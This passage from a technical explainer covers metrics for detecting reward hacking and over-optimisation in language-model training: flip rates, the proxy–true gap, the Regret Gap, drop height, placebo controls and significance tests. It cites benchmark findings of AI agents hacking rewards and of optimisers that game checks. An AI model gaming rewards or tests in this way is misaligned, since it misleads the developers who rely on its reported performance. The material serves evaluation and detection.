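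In August 2026, Sheng and Lu measured negative flips in six updates to openly available language models, released over about two years. Five were between comparable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was a much larger jump in ability, and they treated it separately. They tested each pair of models on two multiple-choice, two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

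The five main updates give 30 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 29, but in all 30 the new model got some questions wrong that the old model had answered correctly. The largest multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU-Pro, has the clearest figures because every model answered the same 3,000 questions. The "fixed" column below comes from the accuracy identity and is approximate because the published accuracy changes are rounded.

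| Update | Change in accuracy | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 points | 277 | about 259 | 29.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 234 | about 288 | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 365 | about 428 | 29.3% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 274 | about 520 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 217 | about 643 | 24.7% |

The change in accuracy ranges from a slight drop to a 14-point gain, but the share of correct answers lost stays between 25 and 30 per cent. Nearly all the difference between a failed update and a very successful one comes from how many wrong answers it corrects.

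The results varied more on other benchmarks. On the MATH set of competition problems, the Mistral update raised accuracy by 1.8 points but lost 248 of 449 correct answers, or 55.2 per cent. The update from Qwen 2 to 2.5 raised accuracy on the same problems by 19.6 points and lost 6.1 per cent of correct answers. The lowest loss rate was 2.6 per cent, for the update from Qwen 2.5 to 3 on grade-school arithmetic, where the old model already solved nearly every problem.

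Some of these losses were probably lucky guesses that the next model did not repeat. Someone who guesses on four-option questions, then guesses again, loses on average three-quarters of the correct answers without having forgotten anything. On GPQA, one of the multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the loss rates were 29 to 47 per cent. Each model always picked its most probable token, so rerunning it would have produced the same answers and could not have shown which correct ones were lucky.

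The study's main purpose was to find out whether anything measurable at the time of answering predicts which answers will break. If a model's confidence did so reliably, an evaluator could estimate losses without a judge. Sheng and Lu scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen broken answer above a randomly chosen surviving one, so 0.5 is chance level. The old model's lack of confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.44 to 0.64 on the HumanEval programming problems, so it did not reliably identify which programs would break.

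The new model's confidence did better on MMLU-Pro, scoring 0.82 to 0.85, when the comparison included only questions that the old model had answered correctly. Over all questions it scored 0.59 to 0.63. The lower range applies to an evaluator without correctness labels, who can't tell which questions the old model got right. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model, choosing the risk signal in hindsight. In three test cases, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. Confidence and similar signals therefore cannot yet replace a judge's verdicts on both answers.

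### What conditioning on a proxy gain adds

The flip rates in that study count broken answers whatever the cause. Developers may have changed the training data, the architecture and several stages of fine-tuning between two releases, and the flip rate does not separate the effects of these changes. Measuring the rate among outputs whose training reward rose addresses a narrower question, whether answers break more often when that reward rises.

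In the worked example, the overall rate of 17.5 per cent is a weighted average of two very different rates. Of the 600 prompts that the baseline had solved, 420 had a proxy gain and 180 did not:

$$17.5\%=\frac{420}{600}\times23.8\%+\frac{180}{600}\times2.8\%.$$

Another tuned model could also lose 105 of the 600 answers, but at about the same rate in both groups. Its accuracy and every version of its negative flip rate could match the first model's. A developer should look for what the reward overvalues in the first case. The reward is less likely to be the cause in the second, so it makes more sense to check for forgetting, for example by mixing some of the earlier training data back in.

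The older measures can be restricted to gains in the same way. Among gains, 100 of the tuned model's 270 failures are new, so the negative flip impact is 37 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent (5 of 110) on the remaining prompts. The relative rate is 62 per cent among gains and 8 per cent elsewhere. The baseline's success on a prompt is therefore much weaker evidence among gains that the tuned model will succeed.

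Conditioning on a rise in the proxy adds little if the proxy rose almost everywhere, since the conditional rate is then close to the overall flip rate. It can also exclude the most important losses, because a proxy score already at its maximum cannot rise. Reports should therefore give both rates.

### Wrong answers among accepted ones

For a pass-or-fail reward, the average reward is the share of answers the verifier accepts, $p$. Let $h$ be the hacked share from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026), the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, then

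$$\text{correctness}=p(1-h).$$

Suppose that training raises $p$, the share of answers accepted, from 0.5 to 0.8, and that $h$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, starts at 0.1. Correctness then starts at 0.45. If $h$ rises to 0.5, correctness falls to 0.40. If $h$ rises only to 0.4, correctness increases to 0.48, even though $h$ has quadrupled. Correctness is unchanged when $h=1-0.45/0.8$, or about 0.44.

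For small changes, correctness falls when

$$p\,\Delta h>(1-h)\,\Delta p.$$

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a continuous-time version, in which reward hacking in Skalse's sense occurs during a run exactly when the left side exceeds the right at some point. Reward hacking in this sense means that the reward is higher and correctness is lower at a later time than at an earlier one.

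The starting value of $h$ can determine whether correctness rises or falls during training. In the paper's simplified setting, the policy makes one choice per situation and is trained against the same kind of flawed verifier. Correctness rose along with the reward when $h$ started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when it started at 0.5. One reason is that wrong accepted answers influence each training step in proportion to their share, so a large share tends to grow faster. This effect can be reversed if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also make them more likely than wrong accepted ones.

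Training logs contain $p$ but not $h$. The paper proves that the complete record of prompts, answers and verdicts is the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, because the verifier gives the same verdicts either way. Estimating $h$ or any other measure in this section therefore requires an independent judge.

The relation needs an extra term if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers:

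$$\text{correctness}=p(1-h)+P(\text{correct but rejected}).$$

A model might get 55 of 100 answers right while the verifier rejects 10 of those 55 for bad formatting. If training then teaches the model only the format, $p(1-h)$ rises from 0.45 to 0.55, but the model is no better at the task.

The hacked share can be far from the failure rate among gains because it also covers answers accepted from the start. For example, if the case in which $h$ goes from 0.1 to 0.4 has 100 prompts, and the 50 answers accepted at the start keep their verdicts and their correctness, then five of those 50 are wrong. After training, 32 of the 80 accepted answers are wrong, so 27 of the 30 newly accepted ones must be. The failure rate among gains is 90 per cent, while the hacked share is 40 per cent and the total number of correct answers has gone up by three. The high rate shows that nearly all the newly accepted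 answers are wrong, but it doesn't mean that the model got worse.

### The gap between proxy and true reward

Wahi defines the gap for a policy $\pi$ as the average proxy reward minus the average true reward:

$$g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

The change from baseline, $g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)$, leaves out errors that were there from the start. If the proxy always scores answers 2 points too high, the gap is 2 for every policy and the change is zero. Zero is the right result because such a proxy ranks all answers correctly.

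If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the gap is $p-p(1-h)=ph$, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Outcomes A and B are the two cases above, and outcome C is a third.

| | Accepted, $p$ | Wrong among accepted, $h$ | Correct | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 45% | 5 points | |
| Outcome A | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40 | +35 |
| Outcome B | 80% | 40% | 48% | 32 | +27 |
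| Outcome C | 55% | 20% | 44% | 11 | +6 |

The gap widens much more in B than in C, but the model improved only in B. A wider gap means that the proxy overstates the result by more than before, but it does not show whether the task result went up or down. Wahi therefore says that neither version replaces reporting the two averages separately.

The gap also requires both rewards to be on a common scale. Reward-model scores have no natural unit, so subtracting an accuracy from one gives a meaningless number. A proxy gain avoids this problem because it only compares the proxy's scores with each other.

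### Rolling correlation

One can also check whether the two rewards move together, instead of subtracting one from the other. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) calculate the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent training answers. They expect the correlation to be near 1 when the reward is healthy and to drift towards zero or below when the model is exploiting it. In their experiment on the legal model mentioned above, the correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020, which they interpret as no relationship rather than a negative one.

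The three-output example from the opening section shows what such a correlation measures. These are the values for that example as optimisation gets stronger:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Average acceptability | Correlation of proxy and acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.70 |
| 0.04 | 0.861 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.784 | −1.00 |

The correlation is close to zero where the outputs are about as good as they ever get. This is not a coincidence. In the formula behind that example, raising $1/\lambda$ by a small amount $\delta$ multiplies each probability by about $1+\delta(\tilde R-\mathbb{E}[\tilde R])$, so the average true reward changes by $\delta$ times the covariance of the two rewards:

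$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{d(1/\lambda)}=\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde R,R).$$

The correlation has the same sign as the covariance. It is positive while slightly more optimisation would improve the outputs, zero at the peak, and negative when further optimisation does harm. It therefore indicates what the next step will do, while accuracy and the loss rates measure what training has done so far. At $\lambda=0.01$, for instance, the correlation is as bad as possible, but the average output is still better than the baseline's.

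This result assumes one prompt and an ideal optimiser. A real window contains answers to many prompts. If easy prompts tend to have high proxy rewards, the correlation can be positive even though the proxy ranks the answers to each prompt the wrong way round. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards would remove that effect. A correlation near 1 is also unlikely for most rewards. A correlation of exactly 1 requires a straight-line relationship, which is impossible between a continuous score and a verdict with only a few possible values.

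### The Regret Gap

Sahoo and Shenk also use a measure that they call the Regret Gap. Write $\bar r_p(t)$ and $\bar r_t(t)$ for the smoothed proxy and true rewards at step $t$ of training. Then

$$\mathrm{RG}_t=\big[\bar r_p(t)-\bar r_p(0)\big]-\alpha\big[\bar r_t(t)-\bar r_t(0)\big],\qquad \alpha=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar r_p,\bar r_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar r_t)}.$$

The Regret Gap uses a factor $\alpha$, the number of units of proxy reward that go with one unit of true reward, to put the two rewards on a common scale. The simple gap does not do this. The factor is estimated from the first 10 per cent of training, when the two rewards are assumed to still rise together. If $\alpha=2$ and the proxy has since risen by 3 while the true reward has risen by 0.5, the Regret Gap is $3-2\times0.5=2$, so two of the three units of proxy reward have no matching improvement in the task.

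Like the simple gap, the Regret Gap can be positive while the model is improving, as in the example just given, where the true reward went up. It becomes positive as soon as the true reward lags behind its early pace, which can happen well before the peak of an over-optimisation curve.

The Regret Gap's weak point is its estimate of $\alpha$. If the true reward hardly moves during the first 10 per cent of training, its variance is close to zero and $\alpha$ is mostly noise. If the two rewards are unrelated from the start, $\alpha$ is near zero and the Regret Gap is close to the rise in the proxy reward. A negative $\alpha$ is worse, because a later fall in the true reward would then make the gap smaller.

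The choice of true reward also matters. Sahoo and Shenk score a correct answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and a missing answer 0. Their final Regret Gap was 1.097, but the collapse in accuracy contributed little to it. The average true reward on their evaluation set fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because most of the lost correct answers and most of the wrong answers became missing answers.

### Drop from the peak

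The measures above compare the model with its starting point. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with its best point instead. They first rescale the true reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best possible scores 1. They then optimise the proxy at increasing strength and define the *normalised drop height* as the difference between the true reward at full strength and its highest value on the way. As printed, their formula is the final value minus the maximum, which makes any drop negative, but they describe drops as positive, so it is clearer to write

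$$\text{drop height}=\max_{\lambda}J(\pi_\lambda)-J(\pi_{\text{final}}).$$

(Here $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation, not the weight of a penalty.)

In the three-output example, average acceptability peaks at about 0.862 and ends at 0.4. The best and worst possible policies score 0.9 and 0.4, so the drop height is $(0.862-0.4)/0.5$, or 0.92. If the designer had stopped at a penalty weight of 0.01, with acceptability at 0.784, the drop height would have been 0.16. The drop height can therefore detect over-optimisation while acceptability is still above the baseline, which a comparison with the baseline cannot do.

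Karwowski and colleagues calculated the drop height, which is how far the true reward ends below its peak, in small artificial environments such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. They designed a rule for stopping training early, which eliminated the drop in every case but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A drop height of zero can therefore mean either that training was harmless or that it stopped too soon to achieve much.

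Nobody can calculate the best and worst possible policies for a language model, but a success rate already runs from 0 to 1 and needs no rescaling. Measurement noise is a bigger obstacle. The highest of several noisy results is usually too high. If ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60 per cent and an evaluator tests each on a different set of 400 prompts, the best result will exceed the last by nearly 4 percentage points on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the peak checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring the drop on another.

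### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | Net improvement or decline | Losses that repairs offset | Task verdicts for both models |
| Negative flip rate | Correct answers that broke | Whether the reward favoured the change | Paired verdicts on the same prompts |
| Negative flip impact | Share of current errors that are new | Whether the reward favoured them; changes with the number of unsolvable prompts | Paired verdicts |
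| Failure rate among gains | Wrong answers that the proxy scores above the baseline's | Whether the baseline was also wrong | Paired proxy rewards and verdicts on the tuned answers |
| At-risk loss rate among gains | Correct answers that broke as the proxy rose | Losses without a rise, including those at a reward ceiling; repairs | Paired proxy rewards and paired verdicts |
| Wrong share of accepted answers, $h$ | How far to trust a pass | Whether errors are new, and whether total correctness fell | Verdicts on accepted answers |
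| Change in proxy–true gap | Growing overstatement by the proxy | Whether the task result rose or fell | Both averages on a common scale |
| Rolling correlation | Whether more optimisation is likely to help | What training has already changed | Many individual scores, ideally compared within prompts |
| Regret Gap | Proxy progress without matching task progress | Exploits present from the start | A reliable early phase for estimating $\alpha$ |
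| Normalised drop height | Decline from the best checkpoint | Which answers declined | Several checkpoints and a bounded true measure |

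## Separating the effect of training from chance, and comparing models

A model that samples its answers can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, with no training in between. Suppose the baseline solves every prompt with probability 0.6, and an evaluator draws two independent answers from it for each prompt. A pair then goes from right to wrong with probability $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. If the proxy reward is unrelated to success, chance alone produces a loss rate among gains of 24 per cent and an at-risk loss rate of 40 per cent.

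Real prompts differ in difficulty, which makes chance losses rarer. If the baseline solves a prompt with probability $p$, and its average accuracy is $a$, the expected share of chance losses is

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]=a(1-a)-\operatorname{Var}(p).$$

A baseline also has an accuracy of 60 per cent if it always solves half the prompts, never solves 30 per cent and solves the remaining 20 per cent half the time. But only 5 per cent of its pairs go from right to wrong by chance. An evaluator therefore has to measure the chance level, because accuracy alone does not determine it.

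### The placebo comparison

The direct way to separate the effect of training from chance is a placebo comparison. The evaluator draws another answer to every prompt from the untrained baseline, treats it as if it came from a tuned model, and computes the same rates with the same proxy, threshold and judge. This requires generating, scoring and judging one more answer per prompt.

The result depends on the proxy. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 prompts. It assumes that the unchanged model solves each prompt with probability 0.6, and that the proxy scores the right answer higher in 80 per cent of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the proxy is assumed to be equally likely to rise or fall.

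| | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 180 | 48 | 192 | 80 | 500 |
| No proxy gain | 180 | 192 | 48 | 80 | 500 |
| All prompts | 360 | 240 | 240 | 160 | 1,000 |

The loss rate is 9.6 per cent among gains and 38.4 per cent among the rest. Accuracy among the gains appears to rise from 45.6 to 74.4 per cent, although the model has not changed, because when a fairly good proxy rose between two answers, the first tended to be bad and the second good.

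A placebo comparison should include the loss rate over all prompts as well as the loss rate among gains, because subtracting the placebo's 9.6 per cent from a tuned model's loss rate among gains does not isolate the effect of training. Suppose training only teaches the model to open every answer with a phrase that raises the proxy score. The proxy then rises on all 1,000 prompts, and the loss rate among gains is 24 per cent, two and a half times the placebo's, even though the model solves as many problems as before. The loss rate over all prompts is 24 per cent in both comparisons, which correctly shows no change in the number of problems solved.

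### More samples and fixed decoding

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes "prediction noise", the variation among one model's answers to the same question, from "data noise", the variation that comes from which questions were drawn. Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces prediction noise and lets the evaluator compare success rates on a prompt instead of single verdicts.

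Sampling more answers per prompt reduces the apparent fall due to chance only slowly. If an unchanged model solves each prompt with probability 0.6, the apparent fall in its success rate per prompt, with rises counted as zero, averages 24 points with one answer per prompt from each side, about 9 with ten and about 3 with a hundred. The cost of generating and judging answers grows in proportion to their number, so using many answers per prompt is rarely practical with human judges.

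Fixed decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, needs no extra computation and removes most prediction noise. But it tests only one answer per prompt, which may not be typical of what users receive. Some randomness also remains. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice on 25,282 benchmark questions with identical commands, and 1.3 per cent of the verdicts changed. Changing the serving software, the number of processors or the type of processor altered 2.4 to 2.8 per cent. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

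Small changes to the weights have a larger effect. Storing the same model with 8-bit numbers barely changed its accuracy (from 42.43 to 42.48 per cent) but changed 8.7 per cent of verdicts. These figures imply that the compressed model lost about a tenth of the original's correct answers and gained about as many new ones. An at-risk loss rate of 10 per cent under fixed decoding may therefore reflect little more than a change in the weights. With fixed decoding, a compressed copy of the baseline is a better placebo than a plain rerun, which would show almost no losses.

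Kübler and colleagues also ran the original model ten times with mild randomness on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On 5,604 of its 12,032 questions, all ten answers were graded the same. They suggest dropping such questions when testing compressed models because the grades seldom flip. This saves money in those tests, but it is poor advice for fine-tuning, because a question that the baseline gets right all ten times and the tuned model gets wrong is the best evidence that training broke something.

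### What a judge flags before any optimisation

A judge can also report hacking where there has been no optimisation. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) compared methods that improve a prompt without changing the model's weights. On 148 instruction-following tasks, each method rewrote the prompt so that a model's answers would pass a set of checks more often. Singhal and colleagues call a prompt a hack if it imposes unnecessary restrictions to make passing easier. For example, one task asked for at least 50 sentences, and a rewritten prompt asked for exactly 65.

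GPT-4.1 served as the judge, with three votes per prompt. It flagged 12.8 per cent of the original prompts, 37.2 per cent after optimisation with the paper's own method, PrefPO, and 85.8 per cent after optimisation with an older method, TextGrad. One flagged original was a request for startup ideas for developing regions, with an instruction to respond in English that none of the checks required.

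The three rates correspond to 19, 55 and 127 prompts. PrefPO therefore added at least 36 flagged prompts, or 24 per cent of all prompts. It could have added up to 55 if it also removed every restriction that the judge had objected to at the start. Paired counts, which show whether each prompt was flagged before and after optimisation, would give the exact number. Singhal and colleagues advise caution about the absolute rates and consider relative differences more meaningful, but relative differences also depend on the starting rate. For example, TextGrad has 2.3 times as many flagged prompts as PrefPO, but three times as many after subtracting the original 19 from each.

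### Selecting on noisy scores

A proxy that uses a language model as judge can give one answer different scores on different runs. Selecting pairs with a positive difference then favours tuned answers that were lucky in their scoring and baseline answers that were unlucky. Suppose the real differences in proxy reward and the errors in measuring them both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_e$. The share of apparent gains that are really falls is

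$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, the share is 25 per cent. Averaging four independent scorings of each answer halves $\sigma_e$ and lowers it to 15 per cent.

False gains usually lead the evaluator to underestimate a problem. If the at-risk loss rate is 30 per cent among real gains and 5 per cent elsewhere, and a quarter of the at-risk answers counted as gains are false gains, the evaluator will observe a rate of about 24 per cent. Chance also inflates the measured size of the gains. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one scoring to decide which pairs are gains and a fresh scoring to measure how large the gains are.

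The same thing happens when someone picks the best of several candidates. Singhal and colleagues ran each candidate prompt 20 times and chose the first that passed every time, or the one with the highest pass rate if none did. Suppose 15 candidates each have a true pass rate of 90 per cent and runs are independent. The chance that at least one passes all 20 runs is 86 per cent. That candidate would be chosen with a perfect score, but in fresh runs it would pass about 90 per cent of the time, like the others.

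*BAITBENCH* includes a task where any apparent improvement must be luck or cheating, because its labels are coin flips. The smallest version has 20 public test rows. The best of 20 independent sets of guesses at those labels would score 71 per cent on average, but would still score 50 per cent on new data. In the runs on this task that the judges did not consider reward hacking, accuracy was lower on hidden data than on public data 69 per cent of the time, and the median drop was half a percentage point. Mild selection on the public score would produce a drop like that. In the runs judged to be hacking, the median drop was 25 percentage points.

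### Why gains and non-gains are not comparable groups

In the invented example from earlier sections, the tuned model lost 23.8 per cent of the baseline's correct answers where the proxy rose and 2.8 per cent elsewhere. Pursuing the reward may not have caused all of this difference. In a medical trial, doctors assign patients to groups at random before treatment. Here, training itself determines each prompt's group, and it may raise the proxy mainly on prompts where answers were already fragile.

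The next table shows how misleading this can be. The baseline solves 600 hard prompts 50% of the time and 400 easy prompts 90% of the time. Training has not changed the chance of a correct answer on any prompt. It has raised the proxy on most of the hard prompts, which had more room for improvement, but on few of the easy ones.

| | Prompts | Baseline right | Lost | At-risk loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
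| Gains, hard | 480 | 240 | 120 | 50% |
| Gains, easy | 100 | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| All gains | 580 | 330 | 129 | 39.1% |
| No gain, hard | 120 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| No gain, easy | 300 | 270 | 27 | 10% |
| All without a gain | 420 | 330 | 57 | 17.3% |

The at-risk loss rate is more than twice as high among the gains, even though every loss in the table is due to chance. Comparing only prompts of similar difficulty removes the difference. An evaluator can group real prompts by difficulty by drawing extra answers from the baseline and measuring how often it solves each prompt. These answers should be separate from those used in the pairs, or the same luck will affect both the grouping and the result.

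Sorting by difficulty does not remove every such problem. On many prompts without a gain, the tuned model may have given nearly the same answer as the baseline, and the loss rate would then be low because little had changed. A useful check is to restrict both groups to pairs in which the answer changed substantially.

### Controls that support a causal reading

Training control models from the same starting point gives stronger evidence. Each control run should use the same prompts, number of steps and settings as the run under study, and differ only in its reward.

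- Training on the true measure shows how many answers break when the reward is right. Any fine-tuning disturbs some existing behaviour, so the number will seldom be zero. The evaluator needs a separate judge or new prompts for the final test, since this run has trained on the usual measure.
- Training on a random reward, such as a coin flip for each answer, shows what comes from the training process alone. Random rewards push in no consistent direction, so the model may move less than it does under the proxy. A low loss rate in this run is more informative if the model has moved a comparable distance from the baseline.
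- Measuring several checkpoints shows whether losses grow as optimisation continues. Forgetting can grow with time too, so the trend is convincing only if it is steeper than in the control runs.

It is best to compare runs on all the prompts that the baseline solved, because these are the same for every run, whereas each run has its own set of gains. Suppose the baseline solved 600 prompts, as in the earlier example, and the evaluator finds the results below. The last row is from that example and the others are invented.

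| Compared with the baseline's first answer | Answers lost out of 600 | At-risk loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another answer from the baseline (placebo) | 48 | 8.0% |
| Model trained on a random reward | 60 | 10.0% |
| Model trained on the true measure | 72 | 12.0% |
| Model trained on the proxy | 105 | 17.5% |

The proxy run lost 33 more answers than the run trained on the true measure, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. This is the table's best estimate of the harm caused by using the proxy, and it is less than a third of the 17.5 per cent that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. The losses among outputs whose reward rose can then help to locate the harm. Developers should repeat each run with different random seeds if they can.

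### Reward errors that do no harm

Training on the true measure is not always the best that a developer can do. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some mistakes in a reward leave training unaffected and a few speed it up. Their theory uses a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. Each possible output $y$ has a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. When the outputs share no features, training changes each logit at the rate

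$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,\Big(\tilde R(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R]\Big).$$

An output's logit rises only if its reward is above the current average, and rises slowly if the output is rare. This makes two kinds of reward error harmless. If the proxy overrates a bad output but still scores it below the average, training generally does not make that output more likely. If an output is rare enough at the start, a wrong reward for it has almost no effect over a limited period of training.

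The beneficial errors involve mediocre outputs. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the rest have −1. Suppose the model initially produces the best output 1 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 30 per cent of the time. The average reward is −0.44, so the mediocre output's logit grows at $0.30\times1.24=0.372$ and the best output's at $0.01\times1.44=0.014$. The mediocre output's logit grows about 26 times as fast, and the model can spend a long time producing little else. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, its logit stops growing and the model moves straight to the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

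They found a similar effect in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. The reward was either half a point for each instruction followed or a full point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. This did not always happen, and in some of their other experiments half points worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

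This is an argument against counting every pair of answers that a proxy ranks wrongly. Shang and colleagues tested a count that ignores wrong rankings when all the rejected answers score below the model's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model as the true measure. The new count usually predicted improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. So nobody can yet tell reliably from a reward model's errors alone which ones will matter.

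Counting failures among gains partly avoids the difficulty, because it includes only answers that the tuned model gave. An overrated answer that training never made more likely will seldom appear. However, a tuned answer can beat a baseline answer that happened to score low and still have a below-average reward, which means training was discouraging it. Comparing its reward with the mean reward of several baseline answers is closer to the theory.

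The harmless errors may also become harmful as training continues. The guarantee for rare outputs holds only if their starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In the three-output example at the start, the overrated output had a probability of only 2 per cent before training, but after strong optimisation it was the only output produced. An evaluation at an early checkpoint would have missed this problem.

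The metric also doesn't cover every kind of harm. If a reward keeps the model giving mediocre answers to prompts that the baseline also failed, no correct answer becomes incorrect, so both loss rates stay at zero. Those answers do count in the failure rate among gains. But to find out whether the reward slowed the model's progress, a developer would have to compare it with a model trained on another reward.

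### Comparing models with different denominators

Suppose two developers tune the same baseline and test on the same 1,000 prompts. Model A has a proxy gain on 700 prompts, and 100 of those answers change from correct to incorrect. Model B has a proxy gain on 300, and 60 of those change from correct to incorrect.

| | Gains | Losses among gains | Loss rate among gains | Losses per 1,000 prompts |
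|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 100 | 14.3% | 100 |
| Model B | 300 | 60 | 20.0% | 60 |

B has the higher rate among gains but the lower joint rate, and the joint rate matters more to users. A developer deciding how far to trust each gain would look at the rate among gains, but the two models' rates are calculated on different prompts. Suppose 250 prompts are gains for both models, and A loses 60 of them while B loses 45. On these shared prompts A's rate is 24 per cent and B's is 18 per cent, so the order reverses. A's overall rate among gains was lower because it also had 450 gains on prompts where losses were rare. Using the shared prompts compares the models on the same problems, though these prompts are not a random sample either, since both training runs helped to select them.

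Excluding runs changes the denominator in the same way. *BAITBENCH* found reward hacking in 20.8 per cent of Kimi K2.5's runs, by far the lowest rate of the seven agents. But 99 of its 178 judged runs contained no logged experiments. Among the rest, the rate was 46.8 per cent, close to the 50.0 per cent of GPT-5.4, the next lowest. The two percentages imply that practically all the hacking occurred in the 79 runs with experiments. The lower figure is the chance of hacking in any run, and the higher one is the chance when the agent does experiments as instructed. Publishing only the lower figure would make Kimi K2.5 look unusually honest, when it often failed to engage with the task.

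### Intervals

A review that *EvalSafetyGap* cites looked at 445 articles about benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. For a single rate, the Wilson interval is a good default. With $\hat p$ as the observed rate, $n$ as its denominator and $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

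It never goes below 0 or above 100 per cent, and it gives sensible results for small counts.

| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, loss rate among gains | 100/700 | 14.3% | 11.9% to 17.1% |
| Model B, loss rate among gains | 60/300 | 20.0% | 15.9% to 24.9% |
| At-risk loss rate, 420 prompts | 100/420 | 23.8% | 20.0% to 28.1% |
| At-risk loss rate, 12 prompts | 3/12 | 25.0% | 8.9% to 53.2% |
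| No losses observed, 12 prompts | 0/12 | 0% | 0% to 24.2% |

The last two rows show why a conditional rate should be reported with its count. A model with no losses in 12 at-risk gains could easily have a true loss rate of 20 per cent.

A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two models tested on the same prompts, and it allows the number of gains to vary. Wilson intervals treat that number as fixed and do not give an interval for the difference. The evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps each prompt's data together: both models' answers, the baseline's answer, the rewards and the verdicts. The evaluator then recomputes the gains, the rates and the difference between the rates, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval.

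If prompts come in related groups, such as ten questions about one document, the bootstrap should draw whole groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. When the questions were treated as independent, the benchmark was too small to separate four of the pairs reliably. When the analysis accounted for the questions' grouping into 14 subjects, it was too small for six pairs.

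### McNemar's test

The usual test for comparing two sets of verdicts on the same prompts is McNemar's. It ignores prompts on which the verdicts agree and checks whether the disagreements split evenly between the two directions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes 8 answers and breaks 1, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, nine disagreements would split at least this unevenly 3.9 per cent of the time, so the result is just significant at the 5 per cent level.

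*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses this exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, and an approximation otherwise. With $b$ losses and $c$ repairs, the approximation is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The original worked example had 105 losses and 125 repairs, which gives 1.57, so even its 2-point rise in accuracy could be chance. Among the gains, 100 losses and 110 repairs give 0.39.

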